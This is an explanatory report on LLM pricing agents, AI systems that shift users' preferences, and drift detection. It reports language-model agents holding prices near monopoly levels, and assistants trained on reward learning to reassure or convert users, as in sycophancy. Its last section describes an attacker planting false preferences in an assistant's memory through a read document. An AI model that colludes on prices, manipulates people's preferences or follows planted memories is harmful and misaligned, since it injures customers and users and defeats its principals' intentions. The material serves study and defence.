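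What an agent can see also affects its prices in other experiments. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices charged roughly the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's price or replacing the history with a summary each roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level. When agents saw only a summary without rival prices and chose a spread of prices every 50 periods, 13% of this excess remained. Switching from a single price to a spread of prices, with nothing else changed, did not have a comparable effect.

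But hiding prices doesn't always help. In a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that had the full history with one that relied on summaries. When the second agent could see its rival's price, it often charged slightly less, and the market price stayed within about 1% of the maximum allowed. When it couldn't, it learned from its own sales that high prices still worked, and the market price averaged 72% of the maximum. These were single runs, so the exact figures mean little, but in both runs the price stayed well above the competitive level.

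Customers in all these markets respond only to current prices. If they also compared them with a reference price learned from past prices, months of high prices might make those prices seem normal, which would let every seller charge more. But a price cut would also look like a better bargain, which would strengthen the incentive to undercut. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

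### Is this collusion?

Fish and colleagues call their result autonomous algorithmic collusion. Keppo and colleagues also use the word "collusion", and judge it by whether prices settle above the competitive level. They argue that these prices harm customers whatever process inside the model produced them, and that even the firms using the models can't observe that process. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term because of its meaning in competition law. As Lee notes, existing law generally requires an agreement, and these agents never made one.

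Researchers also disagree about whether the agents hold prices up as colluding firms do, by punishing anyone who undercuts. Fish and colleagues found that their agents followed a rival's price changes, but only slightly. In the condition with the highest prices, a rival's price that was 1 higher was associated with an agent's price about 0.10 higher in the next period. In Lee's markets, Claude and Gemini agents had mostly stopped responding to undercutting after 30 periods. They lowered their prices after only 18% and 22% of new undercuts, respectively, so a seller risked little by undercutting them.

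Some researchers attribute high prices among simpler learning algorithms to too little experimentation. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that sellers can also reach high prices by repeatedly fitting the wrong demand model and choosing the best price under it. There is strong evidence that agents can reach high prices by themselves, but much weaker evidence that threats of retaliation sustain those prices. If threats do sustain them, making price cuts harder for rivals to detect should help, but if agents have simply stopped experimenting, the remedy may be to give them an incentive to start again.

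### Attempts to bring prices down

Garra tested three remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, using the two prompts from Fish and colleagues' experiment. The table covers seven runs of each version under the prompt that produced higher prices. The competitive price was 1.47, or 1.38 with a third seller.

| Remedy | Average price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 7 of 7 |
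| A warning in the prompt that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages deducted from profit | 1.51 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller charging random prices around 1.47 | 1.33 | 0 of 7 |

The damages grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. Agents weren't told the formula and saw only their reduced profits, yet they lowered their prices. A real regulator would find the formula harder to apply because it would have to estimate the competitive and monopoly prices, which the experimenter could calculate. The third seller had the largest effect, partly because it took customers from the other two, but a regulator can't easily add one.

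Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues gave this instruction to pairs of patient GPT-5 mini agents, and the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. Lee reports that in *Institutional AI* (2026), where agents chose quantities instead of prices, a prohibition in the prompt didn't reduce collusion but an external enforcement mechanism did. The two studies used different models, markets and wording, so we can't tell which difference explains the conflicting results. A firm that profits from high prices also has little reason to add such an instruction.

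One seller changing its pricing strategy may be enough to lower prices across a market. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, analyse a market of N sellers in which the cheapest takes every customer and prices run from 0 to 1. The sellers start with AI agents whose strategies are in equilibrium. One seller with no more than the median profit then switches to a simple strategy that, over time, does about as well as the best fixed price. Collina and colleagues prove that the average market price is then at most about (1 + ln N)/N. This limit is 0.33 with ten sellers but 0.85 with two, so prices could still be high when there are few sellers.

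Lee cites a field study of German petrol stations that fits this pattern. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not after only one had. The protection may not last, though, because Collina and colleagues also show that prices can stay high, however many sellers there are, if the remaining agents can recognise which seller has switched and adapt to it.

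## Which preferences count when preferences change

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any unhealthy food she asks for later. After a while, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food. The assistant must either override her current request or ignore an earlier instruction that she gave for exactly this situation.

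In a second version, the assistant causes the change in Alice's preferences. Its training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health earned more reward than urging her to eat well. She now eats fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first gave the instructions.

The assistant serves her better over time according to her final preferences, but worse according to her first ones. Anyone who claims that a system's outcomes have degraded therefore has to say which of the person's evaluations counts, the one before, during or after the change.

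Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every version of the person that the system could produce. Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, is in such a situation. In his natural state he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to like them, but as a conspiracy theorist he wants it always to show them, even if he stops liking them. If both versions agreed on the best policy, the designer could adopt it.

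### Eight ways to score an assistant

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could choose. We can illustrate how they differ with invented numbers for Alice. Suppose the assistant helps with her meals for ten weeks. Each week it can refuse to order fast food, order it and reassure her, or leave her meals to her. Alice starts out health-minded and is relaxed about food only in a week that follows reassurance. Health-minded Alice and relaxed Alice would rate each week as follows.

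| Judge | Refuse | Order and reassure | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-minded Alice | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Relaxed Alice | −2 | 8 | 0 |

The next table shows what the assistant does under each objective.

| Objective | Whose rating of each week counts | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Alice's as she is that week | Order every week (67 points, against 50 for always refusing) |
| Final | Alice's as she is at the end | Order every week (80 points) |
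| Initial | Alice's as she is at the start | Refuse every week |
| Natural shifts | Alice's as she would have been that week without the assistant | Refuse every week |
| Constrained | Alice's as she is that week, but the assistant may not alter how she changes | Refuse every week |
| Myopic | Alice's as she is that week, ignoring all later weeks | Refuse every week |
| Privileged | That of one version, which the designer picks | Depends on the pick |
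| Unambiguously desirable | Every version's, and none may do worse than if the assistant had stayed out | A compromise, such as refusing in six weeks and ordering in four |

The argument for the real-time objective is that the person living through a moment should judge it. But under this objective it is also worthwhile to change Bob's preferences, because his later approval outweighs his initial objection.

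Final reward evaluates outcomes by a person's final preferences, since people often come to understand what they want. But a system that can change people's preferences can also influence how it is evaluated. Under final reward, the system gains by converting Bob even if there is only one step, because only the converted Bob's preferences count. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive behind the sycophancy of chatbots trained on people's ratings.

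The natural-shifts objective allows for people who would have changed anyway. If Alice's resolve would have faded after five weeks without the assistant, an assistant optimising this objective refuses for five weeks and then orders. But a system optimising it can't help people develop further than they would have alone, and it can still do harm. A trusting viewer would have stayed trusting without the system's clickbait, so the objective uses the ratings she would have given in that case, which favour clickbait. The system therefore serves her clickbait at every step, long after she has actually become disillusioned.

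Under the constrained objective, the person must develop exactly as they would have without the system. This rules out influence by definition, but it may also make the system pointless. Carroll and colleagues imagine Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer that could nudge her to work out. The nudge would energise her, which counts as influence, so the trainer must not give it.

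A myopic system still serves clickbait, and it gives up whatever good a longer plan could do.

A designer who favours one version of a user's preferences over the others has to defend the choice. Philosophers in one tradition would choose the preferences the user would have if they knew all the facts and judged calmly. The designer can't observe those preferences, so they have to guess.

The numbers alone can't determine which preferences should count either. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, but energised Diana does, even for times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her case the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Yet many people would side with energised Diana, who is the product of the system's influence, and with natural Bob, who is not. If both intuitions are right, no rule that uses only ratings and transitions can give the right answer in both cases.

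The eighth objective avoids the choice by requiring a plan to be *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, the system picks one that no other plan can improve on for one version of the person without being worse for another. Carroll and colleagues' example is Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. Every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

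A compromise is also possible for Alice, because each version of her prefers some of the assistant's help to none. Natural Bob likes inaction best and rates any other plan as worse, so no compromise would suit him. The same problem arises whenever one version of a person would most like the system to do nothing.

### How serving old preferences can go wrong

Carroll and colleagues show that using initial reward can go wrong in two ways, even though it looks like the safest choice. The system is always judged by the preferences a person had at the start, so it seems to gain nothing by changing them.

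The first is *lock-in*, in which the system holds a person to preferences that she would otherwise have outgrown. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns its user Charlie's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It will go on encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, if Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences and he later loses interest, the system will push him back towards conspiracy theories. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because if Bob still believes the theories, he will ask for more of the same.

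The second is that satisfying a preference can destroy it. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though his assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it. An assistant scored on his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now rates that life at −10 per step. The system therefore changes Derek's preferences, even if its designer chose this objective to leave them alone.

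Final reward does no better in Derek's case. The best plan under that objective keeps him writing until the last step and then stops encouraging him, apparently so that his ambition returns in time for him to judge the whole sequence by it. Real-time reward, which did badly with Bob, leaves Derek alone. So a designer can't rank the objectives by testing them on one example.

### Past desires

Carroll and colleagues adapted the Derek example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which uses the poet to raise a different question. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, though he never decided that poetry was less worthwhile. He asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now, and thinks most people would find it hard to believe that it does.

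He argues against the theory that a rational person gives equal weight to their desires at every time of life. Suppose someone works for fifty years to save Venice, pays regularly into a preservation fund, and then loses interest because of a new passion. If strong desires count for more the longer they last, fifty years of caring about Venice could outweigh everything this person will want in the few years they have left. They would have to go on paying, although they don't want to and never will again. If a defender of the theory replies that past desires don't count because they are past, it is hard to explain why future desires should count, since they aren't present either.

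Parfit points out that some desires are *conditional on their own persistence*. A person who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants to do so only if she still feels like it then. Most of the preferences a recommender learns are probably of this kind. Ruth would hardly want cooking videos in September merely because she wanted them in March. Alice's first instruction was not conditional in this way, because its whole purpose was to bind her when she felt differently. An assistant that stores both kinds as "preferences" and follows whichever is newest ignores this difference.

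Parfit also separates losing a desire from changing one's mind about what is worth wanting. We can reasonably ignore a desire that depended on a value we now reject, unless we regard the change as a corruption. In that case, the earlier view deserves more weight. He borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a young man who loves risk and spontaneity expects to care about status and security in twenty years. Parfit argues that it would be irrational for the young man to give the values he now finds worthless the same weight as his own. When a person's values at different times conflict, she has to act on the ones she now believes to be right.

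This view is about how a person should decide for herself, and it becomes risky as a rule for a system that can influence her. If the assistant has spent two months changing what Alice values, and it follows whatever she values now, it is following convictions that it partly produced.

### Giving every self a vote

One compromise is to count all the preferences a person has over time. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the group, using a weighted average of their values. The blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I* adds that the present self may be entitled to give its own values a bit more weight.

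Suppose Alice's health-minded self gets weight w and her relaxed self gets weight 1 − w. Refusing is then worth 5w − 2(1 − w) per week, and ordering is worth −5w + 8(1 − w). Refusing is worth more if w is greater than one half.

Pettigrew argues that past preferences deserve some weight. Blandine spent years practising music and studying, giving up time with friends, so that she could have a life in music with other skills to fall back on. Then her values changed, and she now wants to study physics. Her past selves, who cared about something else, made the sacrifices that earned her a university place, so Pettigrew thinks she owes their values some consideration. By the same argument, if weeks of dieting have improved Alice's health, the relaxed Alice who benefits owes some consideration to the values of the health-minded Alice who dieted.

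A libertarian would object that nobody can give you a benefit you didn't ask for and then demand something in return. Pettigrew answers that we have some obligations we never agreed to, such as helping a drowning child. Pettigrew also imagines a group of captives who take turns being the only one who can make decisions. Whoever is deciding should surely consider the others, and a person's successive selves are in much the same position.

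The weighted average also relies on the disputed assumption that ratings from different versions of a person are comparable. Carroll and colleagues add that if a person reassesses the weights at each decision, even reasonable weights can lead to inconsistent plans. And if each self is weighted by how long it lasts, an assistant that influences Alice can shift the weights by getting her to relax sooner.

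### Preferences that fit what is on offer

All these proposals take each self's preferences as given. Work on *adaptive preferences*, which people form unintentionally in response to what is within their reach, challenges that assumption. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the best-known kind. He considers such preferences suspect because they arise without the person's awareness rather than from reflection.

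Martha Nussbaum applies the idea to deprivation in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women who have never had schooling or fair wages may not feel deprived of them, so their contentment is poor evidence that their society treats them justly. Nussbaum argues that governments should secure a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, instead of relying on how satisfied people say they are.

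A feed can produce a mild version of the same thing. If Ruth gives up on recipes because her feed offers so few, her clicks will suggest that it serves her well. Any of the eight objectives that counts her preferences after she has given up would count her satisfaction with the feed.

Calling a preference adaptive risks paternalism, because anyone can use the label to dismiss a preference they dislike. Adjusting to limits is also often sensible, as when a runner with a bad knee grows fond of swimming. One way to tell resignation from a real change of taste is to restore the missing option. If Ruth goes back to recipes as soon as the feed offers plenty of them, she had probably only lowered her expectations. If she still prefers comedy, there is more reason to count her new taste, although this doesn't show that she acquired it in a good way.

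### Education, therapy, acquired tastes and addiction

In education, people usually defer to the preferences a student will have later. A pupil who hates algebra may be glad at twenty that her teacher persisted. An AI tutor scored on her initial preferences would let her stop, and a tutor with the constrained objective couldn't teach her to like the subject.

Learning doesn't always leave people more satisfied, though. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel that would meet her current literary standards. Writing it would raise those standards, and the finished book would then fall short of them. She will regret writing it if she does and regret not writing it if she doesn't. An assistant that tried to minimise her regret would have no reason to prefer either choice, yet few people would say that better literary judgement had harmed her.

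Lock-in can prevent people from acquiring new tastes, even in trivial matters. People who like coffee or opera mostly came to like it by trying it before they enjoyed it. Carroll and colleagues take an example from Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare soups together. One player at first enjoys only delivering the finished soups, but each onion he puts in a pot makes him enjoy that job more. A robot teammate scored on his initial preferences would stop him from picking up an onion, even when picking it up would raise the team's score.

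People who go to therapy have often asked for the change it brings. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness in everything and doesn't want to give it up, but he would like to care about it slightly less and enjoy a little frivolity. That is a preference about preferences, or *meta-preference*. A chatbot that tracked only what Giang enjoys now would miss the one wish that justifies helping him change. Meta-preferences also protect people who don't want to change. Carroll and colleagues admit that their model can express meta-preferences only indirectly, because it rates actions rather than changes from one version of a person to another.

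Addiction is the hardest case for the view that the later self's preferences should count. A person hooked on gambling wants to gamble, and a system that helped her do so would score well on real-time reward. If she was already hooked when the system first learned her preferences, a system optimising initial reward would keep her hooked. But many addicts also wish they didn't have these desires, so their later preferences conflict, whereas the pupil who came to enjoy algebra is usually glad to enjoy it.

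These cases suggest that there is good reason to respect a change in preference if the person asked for it beforehand, or if she still endorses it afterwards when she knows how it came about and could reverse it. Alice's shift to eating fast food without guilt fails the first test and probably the second.

### Judging the change by how it happened

The rule depends partly on how preferences change, and some philosophers would go further and make the process of change the main test. The case for this starts from the weakness of later approval as a test. Carroll and colleagues discuss L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's standard, under which a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Manipulation can meet this standard because it can also produce the approval. In later work, Pettigrew therefore suggests that people should approve both before and after, and unambiguous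 desirability extends this idea to whole policies.

A person's later approval of a choice can be misleading even when nobody has manipulated them. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but if she waits three months, there will be no such risk. If she conceives now, she will also come to love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait. Her future gladness is sincere and predictable, but it is a poor reason to conceive now, since she would love a child conceived later just as much.

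On a process view, we should ask instead whether the system deceived the person, hid alternatives or exploited a weakness. This test works better for Bob and Diana than any comparison of ratings, because a trainer that openly suggests a workout differs from a feed that wears down someone's judgement, even if the ratings are the same. It also allows education, and it lets us condemn false reassurance about Alice's diet without deciding what she ought to eat.

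But an honest process can have terrible results. A system could give someone accurate odds and a clear view of the alternatives, and she could still develop a gambling habit. There is also no neutral process to compare with. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that framing, the order of questions and even the act of choosing can alter what people prefer. If every way of presenting options has some effect, a rule against shaping preferences would rule out every design. The rule could instead forbid only bad changes, but it would then need a standard for which changes are bad, which the process view was supposed to replace.

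### Governing the path of preferences

Kanwal and Tran accept that systems will influence people and propose to regulate how. The system should aim for its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only by policies that keep the path of her preferences within five limits:

- **Inner coherence:** the system may not create too much conflict between her momentary wants, her practical goals, her sense of who she is and her values.
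- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of the period, she should not look back on what happened with too much regret.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences may not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences may not be expected to grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

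Together, the limits catch cases that any one of them would miss. Reflective endorsement uses the final self as judge, so on its own it would allow Alice's conversion. Epistemic integrity forbids the assistant from converting her by telling her that fast food is harmless. The baseline can vary with the setting. For an AI tutor it might be a human tutor, so the system could change a pupil as much as good teaching would. Kanwal and Tran consider this flexibility an improvement on unambiguous desirability, which they expect would often recommend doing nothing.

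The mathematics doesn't yet match the intentions. Let Δ(t) be the distance at step t between a person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline. Bounded influence requires

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

where B is the total influence allowed over the period and δ is meant to limit the speed of change. But Δ(t) measures how far her preferences are from the baseline, not how far they have moved since the previous step. The second limit therefore allows a sudden jump of size δ and forbids a slow change that ends up any larger. The first counts the same change again at every step. If a system shifts someone's taste by 0.1 for good and B is 5, the shift uses up the whole allowance in 50 steps. Over a long enough period, no lasting change could pass, however welcome, unless the baseline would have produced it too.

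Inner coherence is also incomplete because it limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences without specifying which layer should give way. For example, Alice's craving for fast food conflicts with her concern for her health, and an assistant could end the conflict by getting her to stop caring about her health.

Kanwal and Tran concede that their five limits are one possible set, and that they haven't settled how to measure the quantities or where to set the thresholds. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention fails when a person's existing path is harmful, as in addiction, where protecting her agency may require the system to step in. Someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements. They answer that designers already make such decisions without stating them, and that a formal constraint at least opens the decision to criticism.

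That is a fair defence of the approach, but not of any particular threshold. They would also match the safeguards to the system's influence, so a tool with small, temporary effects could use a simpler model of its users. To identify such tools, a company would have to measure how far its users' preferences have moved from the baseline, but it cannot directly observe either the preferences or the baseline path.

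## Detecting drift in a deployed system

Suppose viewers on Ruth's video site clicked on 20% of the videos in their slates in spring and on 18% in autumn. As with Ruth's own clicks, a change of taste is only one possible cause. The videos on offer may have got worse, some keen viewers may have left, or a new version of the recommender may be choosing different videos. A shop has the same difficulty when its sales fall, and its prices are another possible cause.

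We can write the average click rate as a sum over types of user u and kinds of content c:

click rate = Σ share(u, c) × p(u, c)

Here share(u, c) is the fraction of all showings in which a user of type u sees content of kind c, and p(u, c) is the probability that she clicks on it. If half the audience clicks on 30% of videos and the other half on 10%, the average click rate is 20%. If the keener group shrinks to 40% of the audience, the average falls to 18%, although nobody's tastes have changed.

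A company can read the shares from its logs, so it can check how much of a fall comes from changes in the shares. A change in p(u, c) is harder to explain, because a poor batch of cooking videos and a loss of interest in cooking both lower it. The logs also don't show whether the system caused the loss of interest.

Statisticians call all such changes *concept drift*. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) distinguishes *real drift*, a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs, from *virtual drift*, a change in the inputs alone. Losing keen viewers is virtual drift if the system's inputs distinguish keen viewers from casual ones. If they don't, the same loss looks like real drift, so real drift can appear without a change in anyone's preferences.

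### Raising an alarm

Before anyone can look for a cause, they have to notice the change. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls until they are too large to put down to chance. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and factories have long used it for quality control. To detect a fall, calculate after each batch of data

U_new = max(0, U_old + target − observed − K)

and raise an alarm when U exceeds a threshold H. K is an *allowance* for small shortfalls that aren't worth acting on.

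Suppose a site surveys a batch of viewers every day, and the share who are satisfied falls from its usual 0.70 to 0.66. With an allowance of 0.01, each batch adds 0.70 − 0.66 − 0.01 = 0.03 to U. U reaches 0.48 after 16 batches and 0.51 after 17, so with a threshold of 0.5 the alarm comes at the 17th batch. Real batches vary, so it could come somewhat earlier or later. A single day at 0.60 adds 0.09, and nine days at 0.70 bring U back to zero.

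In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) explain how engineers choose these settings. They set the allowance to half the smallest shift they want to detect quickly, so an allowance of 0.01 suits a fall of 0.02. They then set the threshold to get an acceptable average time between false alarms. A lower threshold detects the fall sooner but causes more false alarms.

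Machine-learning software usually offers a mathematically equivalent method called the *Page-Hinkley test*. It keeps a running total of target − observed − K and raises an alarm when the total climbs more than H above its lowest point so far. But Franck and colleagues point out that the software mostly replaces the fixed target with the average of all observations to date. If the site had 50 batches at 0.70 before the fall, the alarm then comes at the 22nd low batch instead of the 17th. If it had only ten, the low scores pull down the average they are compared with so much that U peaks at about 0.24 and the alarm never comes. A company that wants to detect slow drift therefore needs a fixed target and someone to decide when to revise it.

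Both versions need a threshold suited to the size of change the company cares about. *Adaptive windowing*, or ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, spares its users from guessing how fast things change. It keeps a window of recent observations and tries splitting it into an older part and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than

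ε = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m))

it signals a change and drops the older data. Here n is the number of observations in the window, δ limits the rate of false alarms, and m = n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁), where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts. While nothing changes, the window grows and the test becomes more sensitive. The guarantee against false alarms is expensive, though. With δ = 0.01 and two equal parts, detecting a fall from 0.70 to 0.66 takes about 10,000 answers in each part.

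All these methods need prompt measurements of the outcome. Clicks arrive within seconds, but a viewer may take months to decide that she regrets the time she spent. According to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), monitoring performance is impractical when outcomes arrive late, so detectors track the inputs or the system's own predictions instead. This assumes that a shift in the inputs or predictions indicates worse performance. If Ruth loses interest in cooking while the site and its predictions stay the same, such a detector will miss the change.

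### What an alarm leaves open

The alarm at the 17th batch means only that satisfaction has probably fallen below target. Any of the causes above would have triggered it at the same batch.

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) raise a more basic objection to detectors that compare windows of data. If users' tastes change a little every day, each way of dividing the data gives a different "before" and "after", and none of them matches users' tastes at the start or now. Whether a detector raises an alarm therefore depends partly on the chosen window. Alarms are also hard to verify, because real data rarely include a record of when the drift happened.

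Better predictions after a drift alarm don't prove that drift occurred. The alarm makes the classifier start again on recent data, which helps whenever successive outcomes are similar, whether or not anything has changed. In one test, models had to predict whether the price of electricity would rise or fall. Adding the drift detector ADWIN to a simple classifier raised its accuracy from 76.3% to 82.3%, but repeating the last outcome was right 84.8% of the time. Across 11 datasets, ordinary methods retrained at regular intervals often did better than methods with a detector.

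This is a good reason not to use alarms as the only trigger for retraining. The problem matters less if a company treats an alarm as a reason to investigate and has some way to separate the causes.

### Separating the causes by randomisation

A holdout group provides a baseline for detecting drift. The company picks users at random and keeps them on an older or simpler version of the system. Seasons, news and natural changes in taste affect these users and everyone else alike, so a difference between the two groups suggests that the system caused it. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes such a group at Facebook. Its users see none of the changes being tested, so comparing them with other users shows the combined effect of those changes.

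Netflix runs similar tests. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses one that covered 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received every update. The updates increased viewing hours by 0.37%. They also moved recommendations away from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones, and viewing shifted the same way.

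This kind of comparison measures the total effect of the updates. People may have watched different titles only because the homepage offered them, or two months of new recommendations may also have changed what they look for. To separate these effects, the company can later give both groups the same system for a period.

Suppose that in an experiment, users of a new feed have a click rate 2.0 percentage points higher than the holdout group. The company then gives everyone the same feed, and the gap shrinks to 0.9 points. Because both groups now see the same feed, the remaining 0.9 points come from changes in the users, and the other 1.1 came from differences in what the two feeds showed.

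"In the users" covers taste, habits, beliefs about what the site offers, and the accounts people have followed. On X, the followed accounts still differed between the groups under the same chronological feed. The term can also include the system's records of each user's history. A personalised feed draws on that history, so two groups on the same algorithm may still see different videos. Showing everyone the same set of videos would remove this difference.

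The split also depends on which feed the company uses for the later period, because users can show a new taste for comedy only if the feed contains comedy to click on. Measurement should start promptly, before the effect fades or the common feed changes users again. If one group lost more users during the experiment, comparing only those who remain breaks the randomisation.

The same design works for prices, where the later period can reverse the result. In the pricing example above, customers' demand is 100 − 2p + 2(r − p) at price p and reference price r. Suppose one group has paid £16.67 for long enough to regard it as normal, while a holdout group has paid £25. The discount group buys 67 units per period and the holdout group buys 50. If both groups are then charged £20, the discount group buys 53 units and the holdout group buys 70. The discount group's earlier lead came entirely from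 the lower price, which masked a fall in what those customers were willing to pay.

### How Google measured users' learning

These designs are modelled on earlier work in Google's search advertising. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether people learn to ignore ads (*ads blindness*) or to trust them (*ads sightedness*). Running a test for months was not enough, because the direct effect of a change in the ads varied with the season and with other updates. This variation could hide the slower change in users, and the researchers found it practically impossible to correct for it with a statistical model.

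They therefore added a later period in which both groups saw the same ads. This gave reliable results, but only after a treatment that could last several months. To follow the change as it happened, they created a second group that saw the new ads for one day only. Each day they drew its members afresh from a large pool of users who normally saw the old ads. (They identified users by cookies, small files stored in a browser.) On day t,

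learning = click rate of long-exposed users − click rate of that day's newcomers

Both groups see the new ads on that day, so any difference comes from what they saw before.

In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. After each change, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, and one learning rate fitted all ten cases reasonably well. They report that whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, as measured by the ads' relevance and the pages they led to. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reports that both users and the business benefited.

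People who delete their cookies drop out of the long-exposed group, which could bias the comparison. The researchers doubt that this explains their results, because such a bias would be unlikely to track ad quality so closely. The experiments are strong evidence that a system's past behaviour changes how people respond to it, but weaker evidence that it changes their preferences, since someone who has learned that the ads are poor may still want the same products.

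Later work has made the design more precise. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes how LinkedIn's researchers adapted it to members' accounts. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) compares every earlier group of entrants with every later one and gives more weight to the more precise comparisons. In 100 simulations, this produced confidence intervals half as wide as those from Google's design.

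Averaging only over active users can miss the harm done when a system drives people away. In one simulated test, extra ads raised clicks at first, and clicks per remaining user later returned almost to normal. But the ads had also driven people away, so total clicks over users' remaining time on the service fell.

### How long a test should last

Most companies' tests are much shorter than Google's. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, agreed on at a workshop. Typical tests last from three days to three months. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily use takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a one-week test captures about 15% of the final effect and a two-week test about 28%.

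The experts were not very worried about this, because short tests usually get the direction right. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions are mostly changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests, which are the cases where a system might exploit its users:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
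|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Above the holdout group after three months |
| Facebook removed quality signals, such as those against clickbait, from some users' ranking | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher after a year |

Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies tend to end tests that go badly, so they seldom learn how the worst changes would have turned out. Two months may also be too short a benchmark. The sleep reminders described above still affected night use in the eighth week, and in an experiment on the radio service Pandora, some effects of extra ads more than doubled between two months and a year.

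Long tests create another problem because the system being tested keeps changing. Engineers revise the new version, and a learning algorithm changes with its data even if nobody edits it. If both versions learn from a shared pool of data, data from the new version also influences the system the holdout group uses. Separating the data avoids this, but then neither version learns as it would after launch.

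### Asking users

Every result in the table is about engagement, which can rise while users become less satisfied. Surveys provide a second measure and are most useful in an experiment, where the company can ask both groups the same questions.

Netflix's test shows why the totals and the averages both matter. With the updated recommender, subscribers gave 0.57% more positive ratings in total, but they rated a slightly smaller share of their plays positively. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to try extra titles they liked somewhat less. That would lower the average rating without making anyone worse off.

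Surveys can also produce false alarms. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied throughout, and 10% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users answer the survey. If the response rate among dissatisfied users rises to 12%, measured satisfaction falls to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.036) = 0.66. This is the same fall that triggered the alarm at the 17th batch, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Response rates therefore need monitoring along with the answers. A company that fills in missing answers with a model's predictions, as YouTube does, should also exclude those predictions from the alarm's data, because the model can become outdated too.

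### Telling a change of mind from a planted memory

An AI assistant has to detect drift in a single user, with no holdout group for comparison. Suppose its memory records that an engineer likes detailed explanations, and the assistant then reads that he now wants short summaries without code. He may have become a manager, want summaries only for meetings, or be joking. An attacker may also have hidden the sentence in a document the assistant read.

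Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a limit on simple defences against such attacks. Consider any rule that looks only at how long ago the user last confirmed the old preference and which channel the new claim came through. Then

share of planted claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − d

where d is the *total variation distance* between genuine and planted claims, as judged by those two features, when the attacker imitates genuine ones as closely as possible. It is the largest difference in probability that the two kinds of claim give to any set of observations. The reasoning is short. A rule accepts some set of observations, and genuine claims can fall in that set at most d more often than planted ones do. If d = 0.2, a rule that rejects only 10% of genuine changes must accept at least 70% of planted claims.

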